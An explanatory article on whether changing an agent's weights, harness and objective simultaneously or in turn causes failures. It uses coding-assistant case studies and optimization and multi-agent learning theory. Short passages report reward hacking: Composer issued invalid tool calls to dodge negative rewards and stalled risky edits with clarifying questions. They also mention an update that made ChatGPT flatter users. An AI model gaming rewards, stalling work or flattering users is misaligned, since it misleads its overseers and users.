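# Changing many components of a learning system at once: when it causes instability

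## What changes in a learning system, and what counts as a new failure

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes partly from data, not only from rules that programmers wrote. Many learning systems in use today are agents, in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a search engine and taking in the results. An agent includes the model, its instructions, tools, a memory and control code. Any of these can change, and so can the measure of success that developers use to train the model. Developers often revise several of these in the same week, and some agents revise parts of themselves while they work. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether changing several parts at once causes failures that changing them one at a time would avoid.

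### The parts of a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a session in which Qwen Code, an open-source assistant, repairs a bug that makes a test fail. The model outputs a command to run the test, and the surrounding program runs it. The model then outputs requests to read the relevant source files, edit the code and run the test again, continuing until every test passes. Before each step, the program sends the model the entire session history, from the standing instructions to the output of the last command.

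A component is any part of a learning system that someone can change separately, such as the weights, tools, memory, instructions or objective. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The objective is the reward signals or the loss (a measure of error) that training tries to improve. The harness is everything through which the model acts: the instructions, tools, memory and control code. *Co-Harness* (2026), a method for improving an agent's model and harness, divides the harness slightly more finely, into prompts, tool definitions, reusable skills, middleware and a policy for long-term memory.

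These components change at very different speeds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that five open-source assistants each averaged between 1.5 and 18 harness releases a week, compared with fewer than one a week for two conventional programming tools. The Qwen Code session ends with a notice of an update that installed itself. Some changes need no release. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes a research system called Live-SWE-agent that writes and rewrites its own small tools in the middle of a task. Other agents store a lesson in memory only after a task ends, when the full record and final test results are available. Changes to control code and weights usually draw on many tasks. An early change can respond to fresh feedback, but it is based on less evidence.

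Traditionally, a model's weights change when a new version is released. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a much shorter cycle of about five hours at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's engineers collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' exchanges with the current version of its Composer model, turn users' responses into reward signals, compute new weights and run them against test suites. If nothing has become significantly worse, they release the updated model.

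The same engineers have also had to change the objective. They originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the engineers modified the reward again.

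Cursor frequently updates its model's weights by training on pooled data, which differs from an assistant learning from one customer's code. Of the fourteen products that Zhou and colleagues examined, most change only stored material such as memory and skills (written procedures that the agent can reuse). Three also change the harness, and none is documented as updating weights from a user's own repository. This is largely because changes to stored material are easier to reverse. A user can delete a bad memory, but restoring older weights also discards every other improvement made in the same update.

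At these rates, changes can overlap without anyone planning it. Eighteen releases a week is one roughly every nine hours, so a product that combined that pace with a five-hour training cycle would often have new weights and a new harness before anyone had properly tested either. Such changes are simultaneous, meaning that two or more components change before anyone has measured the effect of any of them. Changes are sequential when someone measures the effect of each one before the next is made.

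### How to measure an interaction

Two changes interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let J stand for a system's average score on a fixed set of tasks. The interaction is then

J(both) − J(first only) − J(second only) + J(neither).

Suppose an assistant scores 70. New instructions alone raise the score to 72, and a new search tool alone raises it to 73. If the two gains added up, the assistant with both changes would score 75, but it scores 60. The interaction is 60 − 72 − 73 + 70 = −15, which is the actual score minus the 75 expected from adding the gains.

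Zhou and colleagues propose the same calculation for a model and its harness. They require all four combinations to be run with everything else fixed, and they say the result applies only to the tasks, budget and scoring scale of that comparison. The sign also has to be interpreted carefully, as some invented scores show.

| Pair of changes | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
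|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two improvements that clash | 70 | 72 | 73 | 60 | −15 |
| Two improvements that overlap | 70 | 75 | 76 | 78 | −3 |
| Two unrelated faults | 70 | 67 | 65 | 62 | 0 |
| Two halves of a poor redesign | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 | +15 |

The overlapping improvements have a negative interaction, but the assistant with both is still the best of the four. The poor redesign has a large positive interaction, but it leaves the assistant worse than before. An interaction therefore shows that two changes depend on each other, but determining whether anything has failed requires comparing J(both) with J(neither).

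Rearranged, the formula gives the interaction as the effect of the first change when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. Language models acted as researchers, each with 24 hours to improve a small agent's weights and harness. In one run, on tasks that involve operating everyday applications, the agent solved five more of 51 tasks with newly trained weights than with the original ones. After the researcher model revised the harness, the agent solved four fewer tasks with the trained weights than with the original ones. The interaction is −4 − 5, or −9 tasks. Xiao and colleagues chose this single run as an illustration, and a difference of four or five tasks out of 51 could be partly due to chance.

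Their broader comparison, across 35 systems with trained weights, is stronger evidence. Moving those weights from the harness the researcher model had built to a standard reference harness cut the average score from 19.8% to 2.6%. The same move raised the score of an ordinary instruction-tuned model from 30.2% to 37.8%, so the reference harness could work well but did not suit the trained weights. Coupling is the term for how strongly the best setting of one component depends on the setting of another. But the reference harness replaced the original entirely, so the drop probably overstates the effect of a routine harness update.

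### Installed changes and learned changes

People arguing about the order of changes often confuse two situations. In the simpler one, a team installs changes that are already finished, such as the new instructions and the new search tool. The final assistant contains the same instructions and tool whichever goes in first, so it gets the same score apart from random variation. Installing them one at a time is still useful, because the team can measure the assistant after the first change and then stop or turn back.

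The extra measurement also leaves one of the four scores in the formula unknown. If the team adds the instructions first, it sees scores of 70, 72 and 60, and blames the tool for a loss of 12 points. If it adds the tool first, it sees 70, 73 and 60, and blames the instructions for a loss of 13. To get the missing score, the team has to take out the change it made first and keep the other. This is a form of ablation, which means removing or reversing one change to measure what it contributes.

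Components that learn are different because the way one changes depends on the current state of the others. An agent is trained on records of its work, which depend on the harness in use at the time. Harness revisions, in turn, respond to the current model's mistakes. *Co-Harness* notes that changes in the weights alter "which Harness edits are even meaningful". Let W(w, h) be the weights produced by training from weights w on data collected under harness h, and let H(w, h) be the harness produced by revising h after observing a model with weights w. Starting from w₀ and h₀, one round of changes can proceed in three ways.

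| Schedule | New weights w₁ | New harness h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights first | W(w₀, h₀) | H(w₁, h₀) |
| Harness first | W(w₀, h₁) | H(w₀, h₀) |
| Both at once | W(w₀, h₀) | H(w₀, h₀) |

When two components change at once, each adapts to a version of the other that is about to be replaced. Updating them in turn removes only half of that problem, because the one updated first is still adapted to the old version of the other. This happened in the run that Xiao and colleagues describe, where the weights had been trained under a harness that the researcher model then replaced. Retraining on records collected under the revised harness put the trained weights ahead of the original ones again, by four tasks.

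Early errors can also persist into later rounds. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write their own skills, found that incorrect early skills can keep lowering performance on later tasks. Cursor's engineers give a related reason for their five-hour cycle. It is short enough that nearly all the training data come from the model version they are about to update. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of over-optimizing the reward.

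### Three tests for a failure that is new in kind

A combination of changes can do a lot of damage without causing a new kind of failure. A failure should pass three tests to count as a new kind.

1. No single change produces it.
2. Sequential updates do not reach it, in any order, even when they run to the end.
3. Its form differs from that of known faults.

The assistant that dropped to 60 passes the first test, since each change alone was an improvement. It fails the second because installing both changes leads to 60 in either order. The same holds for any set of finished changes, so a combination that people install by hand can be harmful and surprising but never new in this sense. Only learned changes can pass the second test. Even then, the sequential and simultaneous versions must get the same amount of training for a fair comparison, or the difference may come from the amount of training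 rather than the timing.

The third test leaves more room for judgement. Known faults include ordinary software bugs, new learning that damages an old ability, models that exploit a badly designed reward (as Composer did) and parts that no longer match after one of them changes. The case from Xiao and colleagues belongs to the last group, so it fails this test. It also fails the second test because it arose during sequential change.

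Known faults can overlap, and are then easy to mistake for a new failure. In the table of invented scores, the two unrelated faults lower the score by three and five points separately and by exactly eight together, so the interaction is zero. If both appear on the same day, the team sees an unexplained drop of eight points and may spend a long time finding the causes. The simultaneous change makes diagnosis harder but does not create a new failure.

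Tracing a failure to its cause can be difficult even when the model never changes. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. Users who notice such declines in coding assistants usually blame the model. Every specific regression that the researchers documented had passed all the automated checks. These obscure faults arose without a simultaneous change of model and harness. However, each release bundled many edits, so the experiment cannot rule out interactions between edits within a release. There is a similar uncertainty about the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately.

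### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

The worry predates language-model agents. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper on the long-term cost of maintaining prediction systems, names entanglement as one of the problems. A prediction model learns how much importance to give each of its input features, x₁ to xₙ. If the typical values of x₁ shift, the importance of the other n − 1 features may shift too, and adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. The paper calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extends it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection.

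A correction can therefore do harm. If an input reads ten percent too high and the model has learned to compensate, it will keep compensating after another team quietly repairs the input. Sculley and colleagues also described "improvement deadlock", which can arise when engineers stack models so that each corrects the one beneath it, because making any one of them more accurate may then make the whole system worse. Their remedies included watching for shifts in a model's predictions as they occur and keeping a frozen copy of an input until engineers have vetted the new version, although this means working with stale data. They also suggested isolating models and combining their outputs, but warned that this entangles the models too, because improving one can hurt the combination if its remaining errors resemble those of the others.

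The principle comes from engineering experience. Sculley and colleagues ran no experiment to show how often changes spread in this way or how much damage they do, and a change that affects everything slightly may do no harm. The principle concerns what a single change can do to a system, and it does not favour sequential over simultaneous change. The example of the repaired input supports retraining the model at the same time as much as it supports caution. Sculley and colleagues did anticipate learned changes, though. They pointed out that a live model may influence the selection of its own future training data, which makes its behaviour hard to predict before release.

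People who build agents draw three different lessons from this kind of dependence. The first is that developers should change one component at a time and measure the result before changing the next, so that they can tell which change did the harm. The second is that components that depend on each other should change together. *JoMoHa* (2026), which presents a method for training model and harness jointly, argues that alternating between the two does not ensure that they remain compatible. The third is that the order matters less than the size of each change and how quickly changes follow one another. This poses a practical difficulty for agents because, as *WHALE* (2026) observes, model training and the search for a better harness operate on different timescales.

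## The case for changing one component at a time

One argument for changing one component at a time is that a team can tell which change had which effect, whatever kind of change it is. Another, which applies only to learned changes, is that each update fits the system it is applied to, because no other component has changed since the update was computed. Mathematicians have proved versions of this second argument.

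### Crediting an effect to one cause

Suppose a team has three changes to an assistant, worth +5, +2 and −3 points separately, and their effects add up. If the team ships all three together, the score rises by four points, which looks like a success, so the harmful change stays in. If the team had measured after each change, it would have found the three-point loss and could have left that change out for a gain of seven. If the changes interact, a single score for all of them is even harder to interpret, and ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations.

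Training has the same difficulty, because each reward measures the system and then changes it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of language models that solve maths problems. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the final answer. The simplest training method gives both models the same reward for a correct answer. If the Thinker's reasoning was useless but the Solver succeeded anyway, training still reinforces that reasoning. In some pairings, the Solver did better without the Thinker.

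Their remedy is an ablation on every training problem. The Solver also attempts the problem without the Thinker's text, and the Thinker is rewarded according to the difference between the two results, so it gets no credit if its text made no difference. On MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, this beat shared rewards by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models in the main comparison. Other results were mixed. On another test, one of the same models scored 45% with the new rewards and 57.5% with shared ones. The method also uses extra computation, which may account for some of the gains.

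Both models can still learn from the same batch of attempts. Assigning credit requires holding one part fixed while measuring another, but it doesn't strictly require changing them at different times. The need to assign credit is therefore a reason to measure components separately, and changing one at a time is the simplest way to do that.

### Three components with a shared goal

The second argument would hold even if a team could measure everything perfectly. *WHALE* relies on it when it alternates between training a model and revising its harness, on the grounds that concurrent updates face a moving counterpart. A small example shows why a moving counterpart matters. Let three components have settings x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let the loss be

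½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 0.8(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

In matrix notation, the loss is ½xᵀAx, where A has 1 on its diagonal and the coupling, 0.8, everywhere else. The loss has its minimum, zero, when all three settings are zero. When two settings are held fixed, the best value for the third is −0.8 times their sum.

The three components start at (1, 1, 1), where the loss is 3.9. With the other two held fixed, the best reply for each component is −1.6. If all three move there at once, the loss rises to 9.98, because each corrects the same shared error and together they overcorrect. If they take turns, the first moves to −1.6. The second then responds to −1.6 and 1, so it moves only to 0.48, and the third moves to 0.896. The loss falls to 0.38.

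Spacing out the changes is not enough to get this benefit. A team could work out all three changes from the same starting point and then install them one by one:

| Schedule | Start | After first change | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out together, installed in turn | 3.9 | 0.52 | 2.55 | 9.98 |
| Each worked out after the previous one | 3.9 | 0.52 | 0.385 | 0.379 |

The team in the first row can stop at 0.52, but it has to work out the second and third changes again to gain anything from them.

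The gap widens over further rounds. Each simultaneous round multiplies every setting by −1.6 and therefore the loss by 2.56, so the loss exceeds 47,000 after ten rounds. Updating one component at a time roughly halves the loss in each of the next two rounds. The divergence under simultaneous updates passes the first two tests for a new kind of failure. Each change lowers the loss when made alone, and sequential updates never diverge, whatever their order, because no component's update raises the loss.

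Both schedules are standard methods for solving linear equations. Simultaneous updating is called the Jacobi method, and sequential updating is called the Gauss–Seidel method. *Message-Passing Algorithms for Quadratic Minimization* (2012) explains that Gauss–Seidel amounts to minimizing a quadratic loss one coordinate at a time. *Classical Iterative Schemes*, a set of notes from the Weierstrass Institute in Berlin (WIAS), gives the general convergence results. Either method converges from every starting point if and only if its spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius is the factor by which the most persistent error grows or shrinks per round in the long run. For simultaneous updates in the example, it is 1.6. Gauss–Seidel converges whenever A is symmetric and positive definite, which covers every quadratic loss with a single lowest point. *Formalization of Asymptotic Convergence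 for Stationary Iterative Methods* (2022) credits this theorem to Reich and formalizes the proof.

The example also shows that adding components can make simultaneous updates unstable. With n components and the same coupling c between every pair, the spectral radius for simultaneous updates is (n − 1)c. Two components with a coupling of 0.8 therefore converge even if they always change together, but adding a third with the same coupling makes them diverge.

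Most of the danger of changing components together disappears when they barely affect each other. *Parallel Coordinate Descent for L1-Regularized Loss Minimization* (2011) analyses how many settings of a statistical model an algorithm can safely update at once. The algorithm can update all the settings together if the model's input features are uncorrelated, but only one at a time if the features are exactly correlated. A sensible rule of changing one component at a time would therefore make an exception for components that barely affect each other, although a team has to know which those are.

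A quadratic loss with strong coupling favours taking turns. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) examined more typical cases by drawing a shared payoff at random for every combination of the players' actions. They prove that if two players with many actions each switch to their best reply in every round, they almost always end up alternating between two combinations, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Either player could have reached a stable combination by moving while the other stood still. But with three or more players, simulations nearly always reached a stable combination quickly.

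This is the opposite of the quadratic example, where the third component caused the trouble. The likely reason is that random payoffs have no structure, so the players do not keep overcorrecting the same error. Components with a shared goal can therefore often change together without harm, but this is not guaranteed.

### Two components with opposed goals

Some components have opposed goals. The standard example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A coding model and an automated checker that learns to catch its shortcuts would be similarly opposed. In the simplest mathematical version, one component changes x to lower f = xy, and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither component can do better by changing only its own variable.

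Suppose both components follow the slope of f with a step size of 0.1. If they update simultaneously, the new values are x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x. Squaring and adding them gives

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the solution grows by 1% per step, wherever the components start. After 1,000 steps, the distance is about 145 times greater. A smaller step size slows the growth but cannot stop it, because each step multiplies the squared distance by one plus the square of the step size.

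If the components alternate, the second one uses the new value of x. The quantity x² − 0.1xy + y² then stays constant from round to round, which keeps the components on an ellipse around the solution. Starting from (1, 1), their distance from the solution stays between 1.35 and 1.41 indefinitely, whereas with simultaneous updates it reaches about 205 after 1,000 steps. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that alternating updates also stay bounded for functions of this type with many variables, as long as the steps are not too large. In this example, that means a step size below 2.

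Alternating the updates keeps the components from diverging, but on its own it does not find the solution. The components circle the solution forever, and Bailey and colleagues also prove that they always stay at least a certain distance from it.

Updating one component at a time does make the solution easier to reach when combined with a further correction. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) studied updates with momentum, which adds a multiple of the previous step to the next one. Negative momentum partly undoes the previous step, which damps the circling. Alternating updates converge to the solution with suitable negative momentum, while simultaneous updates fail to converge whether momentum is positive, negative or zero. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) compared a wider range of gradient methods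 on similar problems and also found that the alternating versions converge more easily.

The function xy is also an extreme case, because nothing but the coupling affects either component. In many problems each component has a best setting of its own to some extent, so f curves in x and in y, and both schedules can converge. For problems of this type, Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove that alternating is faster. Let κ_x and κ_y measure how unevenly f curves in x and in y, and let κ_xy measure the strength of the coupling relative to that curvature. Up to constants and a shared logarithmic factor, the number of steps grows as follows:

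- Simultaneous: κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²
- Alternating: κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy(√κ_x + √κ_y)

If all three numbers are 100, these come to 10,200 and 2,200. Lee and colleagues also designed a version of alternation that computes each slope at a point slightly further along the path. This version reduces the total to 300 and also converges on problems like xy.

The older extra-gradient method also cures the instability, but it updates both components together after a trial step instead of taking turns. It matches the total of 300, though each step requires twice as many slope calculations. All these corrections assume that a component changes by small numerical steps, and it is hard to see what negative momentum would mean for an agent that rewrites one of its tools.

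### Agents that share a reward

Reinforcement learning with several agents is closer to how people train AI systems. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the team receives one reward. A single agent can use a trust region, a limit on how far its policy may move in one update. If the limit is strict enough, theory guarantees that the update will not make the agent worse. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee can fail when each agent in a team applies its own limit separately.

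In their counterexample, two agents each draw a number from a bell curve with a variance of one, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The first agent's curve has a mean of −0.25 and the second's has a mean of 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. The trust region lets each agent move its mean by up to 1. The first agent should raise its mean to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive, and the second should lower its mean to −0.75 because its partner's is negative.

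| Who updates | Means | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.06 |
| First only | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Second only | −0.25, −0.75 | 0.19 |
| Both at once | 0.75, −0.75 | −0.56 |
| First, then second | 0.75, 1.25 | 0.94 |

The interaction between the two simultaneous updates is −1. If both agents update together again, they return to where they started, so they could alternate between two bad positions forever. When they take turns, the second agent updates after its partner's mean has become positive, so it moves up instead of down.

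The proof that taking turns works in general depends on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the current policy's average. Kuba and colleagues prove that a team's advantage splits into one term per agent. For two agents,

A(a₁, a₂) = A₁(a₁) + A₂(a₂, given a₁).

The second term in the sum measures how good the second agent's action is, given what the first agent now does. In a sequential update, each agent maximizes its own term minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy. An agent can get zero by not changing, so no agent's contribution is negative and the team's expected reward cannot fall. In a simultaneous update, the second agent instead maximizes a term based on the first agent's old policy, and that term is not in the sum.

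Simultaneous updates can also carry a guarantee. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) explains that the single-agent guarantee still holds if the trust region limits the team's joint change. In the counterexample, both agents could have moved at once and raised the reward if each had moved less than half as far. The failure arises when every agent changes by the full amount it would be allowed if the others stayed fixed.

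Kuba and colleagues also tested practical versions of their method, which only approximate the conditions of the proof. In simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, the sequential methods outperformed their rivals, and their lead grew with the number of agents. On three combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, every method won every time. The robot results are weaker evidence for sequential updates than they seem, because the two closest rivals made all agents share one set of parameters and the sequential methods did not. The lead therefore can't be attributed entirely to the order of updates.

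*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the sequential approach to teams of language models. When one agent changes, the whole team starts to encounter different situations, so records collected with the old team become a poor guide. These shifts compound if several agents change together. *SAT* therefore evaluates each update with the team as it stands after the previous one. A team of three 4-billion-parameter models outperformed a single 32-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.9% on two sets of competition maths problems. This shows that sequential training can produce a good team, but it does not isolate the effect of updating agents one at a time.

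The "monotonic improvement guarantees" in the paper's title are weak. The guaranteed minimum improvement is the expected gain minus penalties for shifting situations, biased estimates and limited data. The first penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest gain that the trust region allows, where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, the penalty is nine times that gain. For any γ above one half, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the formula cannot guarantee an improvement. Li and colleagues derive a similar bound for updating one agent while the others stay fixed, and describe it as a "sanity check" that does not guarantee convergence in practice. The bound that Kuba and colleagues use avoids the problem of the penalty outweighing the gain, because its penalty shrinks faster than the gain as updates get smaller.

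Taking turns also has drawbacks. Collecting fresh records after every update requires more data, and reusing old records weakens the guarantee. *Order Matters* (2023) shows that when records are reused, one term in an agent's bound depends on how much the agents updated before it changed, which the agent cannot control.

Some systems cannot change one component at a time because their components share parameters. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning*. When agents share parameters, updating one alters others before their own updates, which corrupts the calculation for those later updates. The same would apply to an assistant that uses one model to plan, write and review code, because new weights change all three roles at once.

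Even where the guarantee holds, the team may not reach the best state available. Kuba and colleagues prove that if the agents take turns in random order, their policies approach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can improve the result by changing alone. *SeeUPO* (2026), which presents a method for training language-model agents, describes a wider family of sequential algorithms with the same property. A team can get stuck at an equilibrium where every single change makes things worse, even though two changes made together would help.

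## The case for changing dependent components together

Some improvements exist only in combination. Suppose a team has trained a new model to work with a new set of tools, and it tests all four combinations of old and new:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 62 |
| New model | 60 | 85 |

If a team adopts only changes that raise the score on their own, it will reject the new model, which lowers the score by ten points, and the new tools, which lower it by eight. Its score will stay at 70, and it won't discover that the two changes together would raise it to 85.

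A team that already knows the two changes depend on each other could still make them one at a time, adding the tools first, accepting 62 for a while, and then adding the model. Until the model is added, users would have an assistant that is worse than both the old one and the new one. Making both changes together avoids this.

### When one-at-a-time improvement gets stuck

The same trap exists for settings that vary continuously. Let the loss be

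f = 3|x − y| + |x + y|.

The first term heavily penalizes a mismatch between the two components, and the second penalizes their sum less heavily. The minimum is zero, at (0, 0). At (1, 1) there is no mismatch and the loss is 2. Moving x alone to 0.5 raises the loss to 3, while moving both components to 0.5 lowers it to 1.

A different step size would not help. Lowering x by any amount increases the mismatch term by three times that amount and reduces the sum term by at most that amount, while raising x increases both. For the same reason, the components get stuck at every point where x equals y, except the minimum. From anywhere else, the component that moves first takes the other's value. Starting at (3, 1), the components get stuck at (1, 1) if x moves first and at (3, 3) if y does.

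Escaping requires choosing both new values together. Updating both components at the same time is not enough if each new value is just the best reply to the other component's current value. Such updates leave both values unchanged at (1, 1). At (3, 1), they swap the two values in every round, and the loss stays at 10.

Minimizing over one component at a time is called coordinate descent. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case in which this method gets stuck, using the function |x| + 2|y| rotated by 45 degrees. When the function is rotated by only 18 degrees, the method finds the minimum, because changing a single component can then make progress along the valley.

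These traps also occur in ordinary statistics. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (Friedman, Hastie and colleagues, 2007) studied a method that smooths noisy data, such as measurements along a chromosome, by penalizing differences between neighbouring estimates. In one problem with 100 parameters, two neighbouring estimates got stuck at −0.69 when the best value for both was −1.05. Friedman and colleagues avoided this by tying neighbours together and moving them as one. *A coordinate-wise optimization algorithm for the Fused Lasso* (2010) notes that the simple version of the method gets stuck "very often" on such problems.

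Friedman and colleagues also cite Tseng's proof that coordinate descent reaches the minimum if the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function plus a separate bowl-shaped penalty for each component. A mismatch penalty such as 3|x − y| breaks this condition because it involves two components and has a sharp corner. They also cite Bertsekas's proof that, for any smooth loss with a single best value along each coordinate, coordinate descent can settle only at a point where the loss is flat in every direction, which need not be the lowest point. Smoothness alone guarantees less. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015) describes a smooth function of three variables, found by Powell, on which the method circles six corners of a cube forever and never approaches the minima at the other two.

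Even when the method is certain to succeed, it may be too slow to be useful. Replacing the absolute values in the example with squares makes the loss 3(x − y)² + (x + y)², and moving x alone from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 4 to 3. But if the weight on the mismatch is 999 instead of 3, the best single move takes x only to 0.998 and lowers the loss by 0.1%. A team with a noisy test would not notice such a small gain and would be stuck in practice.

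Agents seldom meet the conditions of these theorems, since a tool either accepts a format or rejects it. Rules for accepting revisions can also keep an agent near its starting point. *HarnessX* (2026), a system that revises agents' harnesses automatically, rejects any revision that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Small edits, such as rewording a prompt, often pass this check, which biases later proposals towards similar edits. In a run on simulated household tasks, several rounds of mostly prompt edits gained less than 1% each.

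### Changes that have to be paired

The need to change components together is clearest when the tool format changes. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes its tool calls in XML while the revised harness expects JSON, a different format for structured text. The harness rejects calls that are otherwise correct. A model trained to write JSON would have the same problem with the old harness.

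Engineers can often change such a pair one component at a time with some extra work. They can release a harness that accepts both formats, then release the new model, and finally remove the old format, so that the system works at every step. This is harder when the model lacks a skill. Su and colleagues also describe a harness with a new tool for deciding which parts of a session to keep, summarize or discard. A model that has not learned to use the tool may use it badly, and accepting another format will not help, because the model has to be trained with the new tool.

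A harness can depend closely on its model. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a harness for building whole applications over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so the harness periodically cleared the window and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so the engineer removed the resets. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into "sprints" of one feature each.

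Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these "grow stale as Claude gets more capable". The technology site i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic later removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding assistant, Claude Code, for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

These cases are good evidence that the components depend on each other, but weaker evidence for changing them simultaneously. Opus 4.5 would probably have worked with the resets still in place, though it would have used more time and tokens. The engineer could therefore upgrade the model first and simplify the harness afterwards, whereas in the release table both orders pass through a bad state. When the engineer tried cutting back much of the harness at once, the result did not match the original's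 performance, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time.

### When a component's partner changes

A component tuned to work with another can become harmful when the other changes, even if it stays the same itself. The compensated input that Sculley and colleagues described is a simple case. *JoMoHa* documents another, in which outdated harness guidance caused a later model to fail after 50 turns on a task it otherwise completed in 14. Advocates of changing components together argue that updating them in turn inherently creates this mismatch, because each update leaves the other component tuned to a version that no longer exists.

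Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, measured the damage on seven workplace tasks, including payroll auditing and code refactoring. They first revised a harness around a small model, Qwen3-Coder. They then trained the model to imitate a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did even better in the revised harness. The average success rates were:

| | Original harness | Revised harness |
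|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Weights trained by imitation | 35.5% | 63.1% |

Imitation helped under the original harness and hurt under the revised one, an interaction of −21.2 points. Yu, Bi and colleagues applied the same training recipe under each harness, so the figure applies to the recipe and not necessarily to one fixed set of weights.

The trained model had acquired the stronger model's knowledge, but also a style of planning that it could not carry out. The revised harness for payroll auditing included an instruction to check the output once before finishing. On one example, the original model succeeded in 14 to 20 steps. After training, it produced the correct output but then viewed it 29 times and still had not submitted it after 78 steps.

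Yu, Bi and colleagues then tried a gentler kind of training. The stronger model rewrote only the step where a failed attempt had gone wrong, and the small model learned from its own attempts with those corrections. Its success rate was 79.7%, compared with 78.0% before training, a difference that could be due to chance. The changes were still sequential, with the harness first and the weights second. If the researchers had tested each change before keeping it, they would have rejected the imitation training and stayed at 78.0%. The experiment shows that an update to one component has to suit the current version of the other, which a sequential update can do.

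Retraining a component does not always make up for a change in another component it depends on. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one model's output is another's input. They found that making the first model more accurate can make the second worse, even after the second is retrained. In one example, the first model predicts the positions of points and the second separates them into two classes with a straight line. More accurate positions can leave the classes arranged so that no straight line separates them well. The paper reports the same effect in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

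A team should therefore judge a component by its effect on the whole system as well as by its own test. Joint training would account for that effect automatically, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is often infeasible, for instance when another company owns one of the models. *Co-Harness* also treats joint optimization as the ideal, but optimizes the components in turn because every test of a harness requires the agent to work through full tasks.

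*HarnessX* revises the harness and trains the model's weights in the same round, using the same records, and neither update takes account of the other. With a small Qwen model, the best score was higher than with harness changes alone, by 4.3 points on GAIA, a set of research questions, and by 5.0 points on WebShop, a simulated online store. According to the paper, improving the harness eventually stops helping if the model cannot exploit it, and improving the model helps little if the harness never uses its new skills. These results support changing both components, but they do not show that changing them simultaneously is better than alternating between them, because the comparison did not include alternating and the scores come from the same tasks that guided the changes.

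### Testing and reversing a pair as one unit

When a team changes two components together, the main worry is that it cannot tell which change did harm or how to undo it. Part of the answer is to treat the pair as a single change. Su and colleagues do this by making every candidate a harness together with a set of weights. An AI agent revises harnesses from an archive of earlier designs, matches each with earlier weights or a blend of them, and trains the best pair further. The new pair replaces the current one only if it scores higher by a set margin on validation tasks. In the release table, this rule would compare the new pair's 85 with the old pair's 70 and adopt the new pair. *VACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to alternating updates by testing each proposed harness with the newly trained weights before using it in the next round of training.

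A single score for the pair doesn't show whether both changes are needed. If the old model had scored 90 with the new tools, the new model would be lowering the score, but the pair would still pass at 85. The team can check this by testing the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools before release, when a low score affects no users.

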